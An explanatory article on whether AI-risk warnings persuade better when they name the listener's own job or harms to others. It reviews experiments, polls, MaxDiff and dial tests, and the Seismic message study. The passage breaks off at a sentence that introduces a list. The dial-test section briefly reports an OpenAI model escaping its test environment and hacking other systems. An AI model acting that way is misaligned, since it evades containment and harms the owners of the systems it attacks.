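# Self-interested and altruistic messages in public communication about AI risk

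## What counts as a self-interested or an altruistic message, and how messages are tested

Researchers, campaign groups, politicians and some heads of AI companies warn the public that artificial intelligence could do serious harm, from lost jobs and scams to human extinction. Anyone writing such a warning for a leaflet, short video or speech has to decide whom it is about. The writer can tell the audience that AI threatens their own wages, or that it threatens other people, now or in a century. Because attention is short, one of these usually has to come first.

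Messages about AI risk range from self-interested to altruistic. At the self-interested end is a line from a video script in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from an American polling firm: "Your job, my job... they're on the line." At the altruistic end is a one-sentence statement, described in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), that leading AI scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023. It put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

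### The person at risk

A self-interested message is about a risk to the listener's own job, money, safety or life, while an altruistic message is about a risk to others, such as strangers, the country, humanity or future generations. These labels describe the text, not the listener's motives, since someone who hears "your job" may think mostly of her colleagues.

The possible victims range roughly from the listener to her family, her country, everyone alive, and people not yet born. The listener belongs to most of these groups, and only strangers elsewhere and people not yet born leave her out entirely. "Your family" is close enough to self-interest to count as such, while "American workers" is altruistic by the definition, even though many listeners are American workers. Real scripts also mix the two appeals. The Blue Rose script opens with the listener's job, moves to a promise to protect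 her healthcare and her house, and ends with saving "the American worker". The effect of the whole video therefore can't be divided between the two appeals.

Messages about children are hard to classify as self-interested or altruistic. A parent who hears that chatbots endanger children probably thinks of her own, but a listener without children may still care a good deal about other people's. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages and found that the theme of children ranked second among people without children. A high score for a message about children is therefore weak evidence for either kind of appeal, unless researchers compare parents with non-parents or write one version about "your child" and another about "children in your country".

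Extinction messages are even harder to classify, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the listener too. Trippenbach and colleagues give several reasons why people might turn away from such messages. One is that talk of extinction reminds people of their own death, which makes it very personal. Another is that it lacks any personal reference point, which makes it remote. Both could be true, of different people or at different moments, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for either in the case of AI. The date also matters, because extinction in 2030 would threaten an eighty-year-old listener herself, while extinction in 2100 would threaten her grandchildren. It seems safest to treat extinction messages as a separate category and not to take their success or failure as evidence of whether altruistic messages work.

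### What changes along with the person at risk

Harm to oneself tends to be sooner, more familiar and easier to picture than harm to humanity, which tends to be worse but, to most people, less likely. Psychologists call part of this pattern psychological distance. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) describes four dimensions of distance from the self: time, space, social distance and hypotheticality (how far an event is from being actual). It also holds that people link the four in their minds.

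The same theory also makes the bolder claim that people think about distant things more abstractly, and communicators sometimes use it to explain why distant victims fail to move anyone. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and found little support for it. The team measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55. Likelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance, the dimension closest to "self or others", had an effect opposite to the one predicted, which disappeared once the team corrected for a flaw in the answer options. The participants were mostly around twenty years old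 and the team used a single measure of abstraction, so the theory may survive in some form. But anyone who says that an altruistic message failed because it was abstract now needs separate evidence. The four dimensions remain useful as a checklist for what differs between two messages.

A fair test holds those other features still. Here is one risk, the loss of a job, in four versions.

| | Near | Distant |
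|---|---|---|
| **Self** | A: "By 2028, AI could cost you your job. Your next one would pay half as much." | C: "By 2046, AI could cost you your job. Your next one would pay half as much." |
| **Others** | B: "By 2028, AI could cost a stranger in another state her job. Her next one would pay half as much." | D: "By 2046, AI could cost a stranger in another state her job. Her next one would pay half as much." |

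Suppose four groups each read one version and rate their support for regulation out of 100, with averages of A = 62, B = 58, C = 55 and D = 54. The effect of naming the listener is the average of the two self-against-others gaps, ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] = ½(4 + 1) = 2.5 points. The effect of nearness is ½[(A − C) + (B − D)] = ½(7 + 4) = 5.5 points. A researcher who tested only A against D would find a gap of 8 points and might credit all of it to self-interest, even though more than two thirds of it comes from nearness. Testing all four versions also shows whether the features work together. Here, naming the listener raises support by 4 points when the harm is near but by only 1 when it is distant.

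"AI could take your job" and "AI could cause human extinction" differ in who is harmed, how many people are harmed, when, how severely (a pay cut against death) and how likely the harm is. The job message is also more concrete, because most people know someone who has lost a job. It brings to mind remedies such as retraining or income support, while the extinction message suggests limits on what companies may build. If the job message is more persuasive, any of these differences could be the reason. Likelihood is a plausible one, since Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact.

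Careful wording has limits because readers fill in what the writer leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed this with foreign policy in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Telling people that a country was "a democracy" also changed their beliefs about where it was. A reader's beliefs about everything the researcher did not mean to change must be the same whichever version of the text they read. Otherwise, the measured effect may not match the effect of the one feature under study, even with random assignment. In the scenario-based experiments that they reviewed, only 14% of the studies had researchers who showed any awareness of the problem.

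In the job example, a reader of version B might infer that AI threatens only the sort of work done in other states. A reader of version A, who knows her own job well, might find the prediction less believable than she would for a stranger. Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Specifying background details, such as the date, helped with those details and closely associated ones, but not with others. Building a chance event into the story helped more broadly but created other problems. They also recommend asking each group about the features that should match. AI studies could easily adopt this check by asking when the event would happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be.

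### Four ways to test a message

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign respondents by chance to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Differences between the groups' answers then reflect the messages plus some random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists. Hoes and Gilardi showed separate groups five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and showed a control group none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

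If a study finds two messages equally persuasive but has no control group, nobody can tell whether both worked or neither did. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) warn in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that a small difference between two messages is compatible with both being highly effective.

Such an experiment measures an average effect, usually minutes after one reading, among people who have agreed to pay attention. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a list of corrections to a 2024 article by Hewitt and colleagues on American campaign adverts, puts an advert's effect in a survey at about 100 times its effect in the field for 2020 races below the presidency. That figure concerns votes, where opinions are firm. Views on AI may be easier to change, but messages about it probably also have smaller effects outside experiments.

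In a before-and-after survey, everyone answers questions, sees the same message and answers again, with no separate groups. Early work on extinction warnings used this method. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes a study that surveyed American and Dutch respondents before and after they saw news articles and videos. The method needs fewer respondents because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the effect of differences between people.

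The before-and-after design also inflates results. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested the same arguments with both designs. An argument that officials in Washington, D.C. had been in corruption scandals lowered support for making the city a state by 2.2 percentage points in the randomised version and 9.2 in the before-and-after version. An argument that government bargaining over drug prices could limit access to new medicines lowered support for the bargaining by 23 points in the first and 51 in the second. The most likely explanation is that people who hear a question again straight after an argument take it as an invitation to revise their answer, or as a question about the argument. The gap on corruption fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the two sets of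 figures would have led a campaigner to very different conclusions. Before-and-after results are therefore not directly comparable with experimental ones.

Another problem is that people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are very different from the general public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 whose answers could be matched, the median estimate after the event was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment.

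The two designs work well together. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), respondents answered questions, read one of several packets of text and answered again. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles on severe risks and was included to check that a single reading could shift opinion at all. Because every group answers twice, subtracting one group's change from another's removes most of the effect of asking twice.

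In MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, respondents see a series of small sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling in each. Trippenbach and colleagues gave each respondent 15 sets of four drawn from 18 messages, so each person saw each message a little over three times on average. They prefer this to rating scales, on which people tend to rate everything highly. Ruia, in *MaxDiff for Message and Policy Testing*, written for Democratic campaigns, says the method is meant to answer the question "If I have to talk about X, what should I say?"

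Whether one message is more compelling than another is a narrower question than whether to talk about a topic at all. MaxDiff scores are relative, so a message can rank last and still persuade people, or rank first without persuading anyone. Respondents also judge how compelling the messages are, which is different from changing their minds. Someone who already worries about her job may well pick the job message as most compelling even though it didn't change her view.

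In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down while a message plays. The record shows which sentence lost the group's support, and the discussion afterwards often shows why, which no questionnaire does as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. For the second round, the firm replaced warnings from AI company heads, whom conservatives had found unconvincing, with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, an episode named after the company Hugging Face. The firm credits the new story with "a sizable persuasive effect".

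This conclusion may be right, but a dial test designed this way cannot settle it; dial tests are better for choosing what to include in an experiment. Between rounds, the firm also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. The groups were small, and Engagious reports no control group. The script also ran in a fixed order, from jobs and harm to children through to catastrophe, so people had already heard about jobs when they reacted to the catastrophe passage.

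### What a test measures

A message can succeed in at least five ways. It can change what people believe about a risk, how much they worry, which policies they support, how important they think the issue is, or what they do.

Belief in an AI risk includes both how likely people think a harm is and how bad they think it would be. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it. They then realised that the answers might mix these two judgements, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately from then on. Across three studies they measured 19 outcomes, and they measured support for a petition separately from signing one.

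Worry is a feeling and may not match what a person believes. Research on fear appeals (messages meant to persuade by arousing fear) treats worry as something that can prompt action or denial. Support for a policy may not match either worry or belief. In the first round of Engagious' groups, respondents backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Salience is how important people rate an issue compared with other issues. Voters can agree with a warning about AI and still vote based on something else, such as grocery prices. Salience has been AI's weakest measure. In Blue Rose Research's polling from early 2026, 57% of Americans said that AI was advancing too fast, but AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, even after rising more than any other issue in a year.

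Few tests observe whether people take action, such as signing a petition, donating, calling a representative or voting. More often, researchers ask people what they would do, as Trippenbach and colleagues did when they asked which messages would make respondents most likely to act. People are not especially good at predicting their own actions.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies covering 22 kinds of message variation, finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If this carries over to AI, the message that shifts attitudes most will usually also shift behaviour most. That message may still have only a small effect on behaviour, and the review did not compare effects on salience.

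### How many people a test needs

Small tests miss real differences. For two messages, the number of people that each one needs is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference between the messages in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 500 people per message, d comes to about 0.18. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, this is a gap of about 9 percentage points. A difference of 0.05, or 2.5 points, needs about 6,300 people per message. So when a study with 500 per group finds "no difference" between a self-interested and an altruistic message, a gap of several points may still be there.

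O'Keefe and Hoeken collected 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers face, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics. The typical average difference in persuasiveness was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which about 400 people per message would be enough to detect. The range of results to expect in the next study generally included differences in both directions, so the form that persuades better on average can do worse in a given case.

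Finished campaign adverts differ less in their effects. According to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the standard deviation of their true effects on vote choice was 1.4 percentage points in 2018, and 0.5 and 0.3 points in two sets of races in 2020. Detecting a 1.4-point difference between two adverts takes about 20,000 people per advert.

Good design brings these numbers down. In the four-version example, every respondent counts towards both comparisons, so 500 people per version puts 1,000 on each side of the self-or-others question and lowers the detectable difference to about 0.13. Asking the main question both before and after the message helps more. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the experiment needs only about 36% as many people. Questions about combinations require more people. To learn whether naming the listener matters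 more for near harms than for distant ones, a researcher needs four times as many people as for a simple effect of the same size. The same is true of testing whether a message works better on Republicans than on Democrats when the sample splits evenly between them.

Measuring many outcomes creates the opposite risk of finding effects that don't exist. If a message has no effect on any of 19 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will still be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance and reported both raw and adjusted p-values. Campaign groups seldom publish preregistered hypotheses or adjusted p-values, so a single striking result from a long questionnaire is worth testing again before anyone bases a campaign on it.

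## Surveys that ask about risk to oneself and risk to society

In most American surveys that ask about both, more people worry about the risk of AI to society than about the risk to themselves. This may be a reasonable starting point for a campaigner choosing between a message about "your job" and one about "other people's jobs".

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. As Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?*, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, and 35% did so for their own lives. Of all respondents, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4% (about ten people) were more concerned about themselves.

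Part of that lopsided result comes from how the question is set up. Society includes the respondent, so anyone who expects AI to ruin her own life has a reason to worry about society too, while someone with a safe job can worry about society alone. The average gap was also only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5.

Clearer Thinking then described 16 specific harms. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most, and job losses came fourth. The description of scams used personal examples, such as "faking the voice of someone you know". People who feel calm about AI's overall effect on their lives may still be alarmed by a specific harm that could happen to them.

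### How large the gap is

Larger polls from 2026 also pair a question about society with one about the respondent. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), used the same wording and time span for both. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar pair from an April Fox News poll. A March Fox News poll and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both asked about jobs.

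| Poll | Society | Oneself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, 5,119 adults | 40% expect a negative impact on society over 20 years | 31% expect a negative impact on them personally over 20 years | 9 points |
| Balara, 1,001 voters | 38% say AI hurts people's daily lives | 30% say it hurts their own personal life | 8 points |
| Fox News, 1,001 voters | 59% expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years | 31% of employed voters worry about losing their own job within five years | 28 points |
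| Quinnipiac University, 1,397 adults | 70% expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 30% of employed adults are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 40 points |

When the questions match closely, the gap is 8 or 9 points. The job polls have much larger gaps, but their questions differ in more than who is at risk. The polls compare all respondents' predictions about the labour market as a whole with employed respondents' worries about their own jobs. If AI were going to remove one job in ten and everybody knew it, every respondent would be right to predict fewer jobs, and most workers would still be right to expect to keep theirs. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, said that people find it easier to forecast a worse job market than to imagine losing out themselves. That may be true, but the poll could look much the same if everyone judged their own chances correctly.

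In the Pew survey, the gap between the personal and societal figures was 11 points among people under 30, 9 points among those aged 30 to 49, and 9 points among those aged 50 and over. The similar gaps help to rule out the explanation that the personal figure is lower because older people expect to retire or die within the 20-year span, before AI could hurt them.

People can rate their own risk lower because they expect AI to benefit them or because they expect it not to affect them. Balara's poll supports the second explanation. In it, 43% of voters said AI makes no difference to their personal life, while 28% said it makes no difference to people's daily lives. On both questions, about 54% of the voters who saw a difference said AI hurts, so the whole gap comes from people who see no effect on themselves.

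YouGov (2026) found more optimism. In its poll with *The Economist*, 37% of Americans expected AI to affect them positively and 35% negatively, while 17% expected it to affect the economy positively and 41% negatively. YouGov notes that Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other Americans' lives on many other topics, so some of the gap may have little to do with AI. A self-interested message needs to show people who think AI won't affect them how it could, and give people who expect to gain from it a reason to change their minds.

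In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people about job worries. It found that 79% were concerned about young people having fewer job opportunities because of AI, and 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to it. However, the family question covered only the next year, while the question about young people had no time limit. Another question without a time limit asked about AI driving down wages for "people like you", and 72% were concerned. This suggests that a good part of the 23-point difference comes from the one-year limit, though the comparison is imperfect because lower wages are not the same as lost jobs.

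In the same list, 56% were concerned about a family job loss in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about one for any reason. The general concern should be at least as common, since it includes jobs lost to AI. Some people were probably expressing a feeling about AI, so it would be a mistake to read these percentages as careful estimates of personal risk.

It also matters whether a question asks only about the respondent's own job. Konduparty (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. That is far above the roughly 30% of workers who worry about their own jobs, but below the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who worried about the increased use of AI in general, as Lange and Rozen (2026) report in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. In the Annenberg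 Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two national surveys, adults were asked about losing their job or hours, and 30% said they were not working. A message that AI could take their job does not literally apply to these adults, but one about a daughter's job might.

Some questions reverse the usual gap. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) gives net ratings, in which a negative number means that more people expect harm than benefit. Jobs followed the usual pattern, at −49 for the United States and −43 for the respondent's community. But people rated the effect on their local economy worse than the effect on the national economy, at −20 and −9. Data centres may be the reason, because their harms fall on particular towns. "Your data privacy" had the worst rating of all 14 items, at −50. As with scams, people readily see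 a threat to themselves when they can picture how it would affect them.

### Older explanations for the gap

Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook offered one explanation in 1984, which they called the impersonal impact hypothesis. In three studies, they found that media reports mainly changed people's judgements about how serious or common a problem was in society, and had less influence on judgements about their own risk. For example, a bank clerk who reads about layoffs in another industry may become gloomier about the economy but still judge her own job by what she sees at the bank.

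Recent trends give this idea mixed support. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. The belief about society rose more, as the hypothesis predicts. In Gallup's polls, the two rose by almost the same amount. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up six points in a year. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points. None of these polls can separate the effect of news from the effect of AI arriving in people's workplaces.

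If people judge their own risk by experience, those who use AI at work should worry more about their jobs. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. But the Annenberg figures for February and March 2026 show little difference among workers, with about 42% of heavy users and 39% of light users worried about losing their jobs or hours. The two surveys define heavy use differently, and people in occupations exposed to AI may use it more, so it isn't clear how much of the fear comes from using it.

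A similar pattern appears in research on voting. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet, in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), found that Americans' votes followed their judgements of the national economy more closely than their own financial troubles. Kinder and Kiewiet warned against taking this as evidence of altruism. A selfish voter may also look at the national economy, because it is a better guide to the government's competence, and so to her own future, than her last pay cheque is.

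The political scientist Gerald Kramer objected in 1983 that such surveys could hide self-interest. People's finances change for many reasons that no government controls, such as illness or promotion, and voters don't credit or blame the president for them. If self-interested voters react only to the changes that government causes, a survey that lumps all changes together will make self-interest look weak. This objection may matter for AI because a worker whose employer says it replaced her with software has a clearer cause to blame than most people who lose a job, and may also have a clearer policy to demand.

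Self-interest is easier to find when a policy clearly burdens an identifiable group. Donald Green and Ann Gerken (1989) found that smokers and non-smokers differed sharply over smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes. Most proposals to regulate AI don't clearly burden any such group of ordinary voters. A licensing rule for AI developers might save an accountant's job, but she would have to follow a long chain of reasoning to see how.

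People also tend to overestimate how strongly self-interest influences others. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner showed this in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998). In one study, students expected a payment to greatly affect whether other students would give blood, but it had much less effect on whether they said they would give blood themselves. In other studies, people overestimated how much belonging to an affected group shaped opinions on a policy. Campaigners probably make the same mistake. If so, they will think a message about "your job" is a safer choice than it is, which is a good reason to test it against an altruistic version.

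### The arithmetic of signing a petition

*Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), by Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that self-interest drives political action. Its argument about voting applies to petitions too. One signature is very unlikely to change the outcome, but if it does, it changes the outcome for everyone.

Suppose a petition would protect workers who each stand to lose $100,000 to AI. Let p be the chance that one more signature makes the difference, S the amount each worker stands to lose, N the number of other workers, and w the weight that the signer gives to a stranger's dollar compared with her own. The expected value of signing, in her own eyes, is

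p × S + p × N × w × S

As an illustration, p could be one in ten million, N ten million and w one thousandth, meaning that she cares a thousand times more about herself than about any one stranger. The first term, her own stake, is then $100,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or one cent. The second term covers ten million times as many people at a thousandth of the weight, so it is 10,000 times larger, or $100.

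If signing takes time she values at two dollars, her own stake is far too small to justify it. Her concern for others easily justifies it, and would still just do so if she cared one-fiftieth as much about strangers as the example assumes. The result also holds at a larger scale. With 100 million other workers and a chance of one in 100 million, her own stake shrinks to a tenth of a cent, but the value to others stays at $100. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan used this property to explain why voting in very large elections can make sense.

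The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows for a petition about AI. If p is one in ten billion, the value to others falls to ten cents, and signing is no longer worthwhile. Hardly anyone does this calculation before signing. People respond weakly to the number of victims, and many sign because a friend asked them to or because they are angry.

Still, campaigners could easily miss that a worker who fears for her own job has better options than politics. If a training course would lower her chance of losing $100,000 by one percentage point, it is worth $1,000 to her, or 100,000 times her own stake in the petition. She might therefore believe a message about her job and act on it by taking a course instead of contacting her representative.

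### Whether the more common worry makes the better message

These surveys don't show that messages about society persuade better. When most people already share a worry, a message about it may have few people left to persuade. If 79% are already concerned about young people's job prospects, a message on that subject can win over at most another 21%, while a message about job losses in the listener's own family could win over up to 44%. But the people who aren't yet concerned may be the hardest to persuade. In Quinnipiac's poll, 48% of employed adults were "not concerned at all" that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and some of them presumably have good reasons. Campaigners can't determine from survey percentages which of these effects is larger.

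Support for protecting workers extends well beyond those who fear for their own jobs. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans think it highly important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops. Only about three in ten workers worry about their own jobs, so most of this support must come from people without that worry. But it is easy to agree that something is important, and about as many people said the same of keeping AI under human control.

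It is harder to tell whether personal exposure changes policy views, but the Annenberg survey from February and March 2026 allows a rough check because it breaks down both job worry and views on regulation by group.

| Group | Worried about losing own job or hours | Say government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| Ages 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| Ages 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
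| Ages 65+ | 8% | 73% |
| Democrats | 35% | 77% |
| Republicans | 21% | 53% |

Age groups that worry more about their own jobs tend to want less regulation, while supporters of parties that worry more tend to want more of it. Age and party also affect views on regulation for many reasons besides job worry, and most people over 65 have no job to lose. Neither pattern therefore shows whether a worried individual wants more regulation than an otherwise similar person who isn't worried.

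Studies of individuals come closer to an answer. In *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that Europeans in occupations more exposed to automation were more likely to favour redistribution. But workers weren't randomly assigned to occupations, and those in exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. In experiments described in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

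Zhang's result shows that people can accept that the threat of job loss is real and still want the same policies as before, which is a reason for caution about any message on job loss. But her study predates ChatGPT, and she asked about older policies on which many people had settled views. Opinions on rules for AI companies, which are newer, may change more easily.

Personal exposure to a risk may affect whether people act more than whether they agree. Andrea Campbell (2002) found that poorer older Americans, who depend most on Social Security, the public pension, were more likely than richer ones to take political action over it, although richer people are more active on most issues. Pensioners have a large, regular payment to defend and organisations that tell them when it is in danger, while workers who fear AI mostly have neither. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver whom the Associated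 Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, said that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Ratner and Miller, in *The Norm of Self-Interest and Its Effects on Social Action* (2001), found that people expected others to think badly of them for campaigning on an issue that didn't affect them, which kept some from acting on views they sincerely held. People with no personal stake became as likely to act as those with one when the researchers gave them a reason to feel that the cause was theirs too. An altruistic message about AI and jobs might therefore do better if it explicitly invites people whose own jobs are safe. An inexpensive test would be to address one version of a petition to "workers at risk from AI" and another to "everyone who cares about them".

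## Jobs and children against extinction: the Seismic test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners who want the public to act on AI should start with jobs and children. Many people who warn about AI came to the subject through fear of catastrophe and tend to start there instead. Trippenbach's team wrote the paper for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public interest in AI, with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper makes probably the fullest case so far for opening with harms close to the listener, though those harms sometimes fall on other people.

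### Why extinction might be a poor opening

Part of their argument is based on terror management theory, which dates from the 1980s. According to this theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to the values of their culture, which give life a purpose beyond survival. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone might therefore push the thought away, or fall back on what she already believes, before asking what anyone could do about it.

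People are also bad at judging exponential growth. Suppose AI systems can finish tasks that take a person up to one hour, and this limit doubles every six months. After a year, the limit is four hours. A listener who expects it to grow by another three hours every year would predict 16 hours after five years, but the true figure is 1,024. A warning that AI could escape human control within a few years sounds absurd to her.

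The last part of the argument is about the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In a well-known 1977 experiment by Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker, people remembered adjectives better after being asked whether the words described them than after being asked about the words' meaning or sound. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear weapons. The people who campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s had lived through the Second World War, and many millions of them remembered bombed cities, but nobody remembers an AI catastrophe.

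These ideas are reasonable, but they support a message about jobs less than they might seem to. The warning "AI will take your job by 2028" also depends on AI soon doing work that it can't do today, so a listener who underestimates exponential growth should doubt it too. The self-reference effect is a finding about memory, and someone may remember a message about her own job without acting on it.

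### The trouble with terror management theory

The evidence on reminders of death is weaker than its place in psychology textbooks suggests. In a typical experiment, one group writes about their own death and another writes about something else, and researchers check whether the first group defends its culture more strongly. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat one of the best-known versions with more than 2,200 participants at 21 American labs. The study tested whether writing about death made participants prefer the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

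It made little or no difference, with an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Half of the labs had detailed advice from researchers who had worked on the theory, and they did no better than the labs without it. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same data in many ways, and most of the analyses counted against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, a smaller project with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, also failed to find the effect on patriotism.

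One reason for caution about the larger failure is that the labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. One of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. The unusual political climate could have changed how Americans reacted to essays about America.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step in the theory, that reminders of death make people think about death. This step matters more for AI warnings. Across 22 labs in 11 countries, 3,447 students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then filled in word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Writing about death had a small effect, producing about 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six.

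But the theory's supporters had also argued that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that these thoughts return after a delay. Rife and colleagues instead found that death-related words were most common straight after the writing task. This weakens the claim that people push talk of extinction away, but doesn't rule it out, because the students had agreed to write about death, whereas someone watching a video on her phone can skip it. A campaigner could test the claim by recording how soon viewers leave videos about extinction, about job loss and about some other frightening subject.

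Trippenbach and colleagues only inferred this explanation. The ranking would be the same if people turned away from extinction messages for some other reason, such as finding them unbelievable.

### How choices between messages become a score

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans through five panel providers. They set demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They had written three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length so that longer ones wouldn't have an advantage.

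Respondents then made their MaxDiff picks based on which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

In an invented example of how these picks become scores, ten people each see the same four messages and choose the best and the worst.

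| Message | Best picks | Worst picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 2 | (4 − 2) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 2 | 3 | (2 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.1 |
| Extinction | 1 | 4 | (1 − 4) ÷ 10 = −0.3 |

The score is the number of best picks minus the number of worst picks, divided by the number of times the message appeared. Researchers often fit a statistical model to the choices instead, but either way, a score of zero means the message was picked as best about as often as worst.

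In the example, the jobs and children messages have the same score, although more people picked jobs as best and more picked it as worst. A campaigner who wanted to avoid annoying anybody might prefer the message about children. The scores add up to zero, as they always do when every message appears equally often, because every best pick comes with a worst pick. Even if all 18 messages were excellent, some would still score below zero.

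### The ranking

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which drew what Trippenbach and colleagues call "modest engagement". People picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk scored lowest.

The three messages about children scored close together, so choosing the wrong wording is less of a risk for a campaigner. The mental health messages varied much more. One of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme, which was zero without it. If the other two messages had each scored zero and the therapist message −0.3, for example, the theme would have averaged −0.1, even though two of its three messages did no worse than average.

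Comparing themes with only three messages each is a weakness of the test. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the scores for these 18 are probably quite precise, but they are a much less precise guide to how other messages about extinction or mental health would perform. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend testing more messages, though they also believe that theme matters more than presentation.

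The therapist message is also a problem for the paper's title. It describes a harm that is already happening, as concretely as one sentence can, but it did not do well, so concreteness alone is not enough. The team's explanation is that the story, though vivid, was detached from people's lives. On jobs and children, plain statements of the risk worked better than stories or appeals to what most people think.

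Some differences between groups are easy to miss in the headline result:

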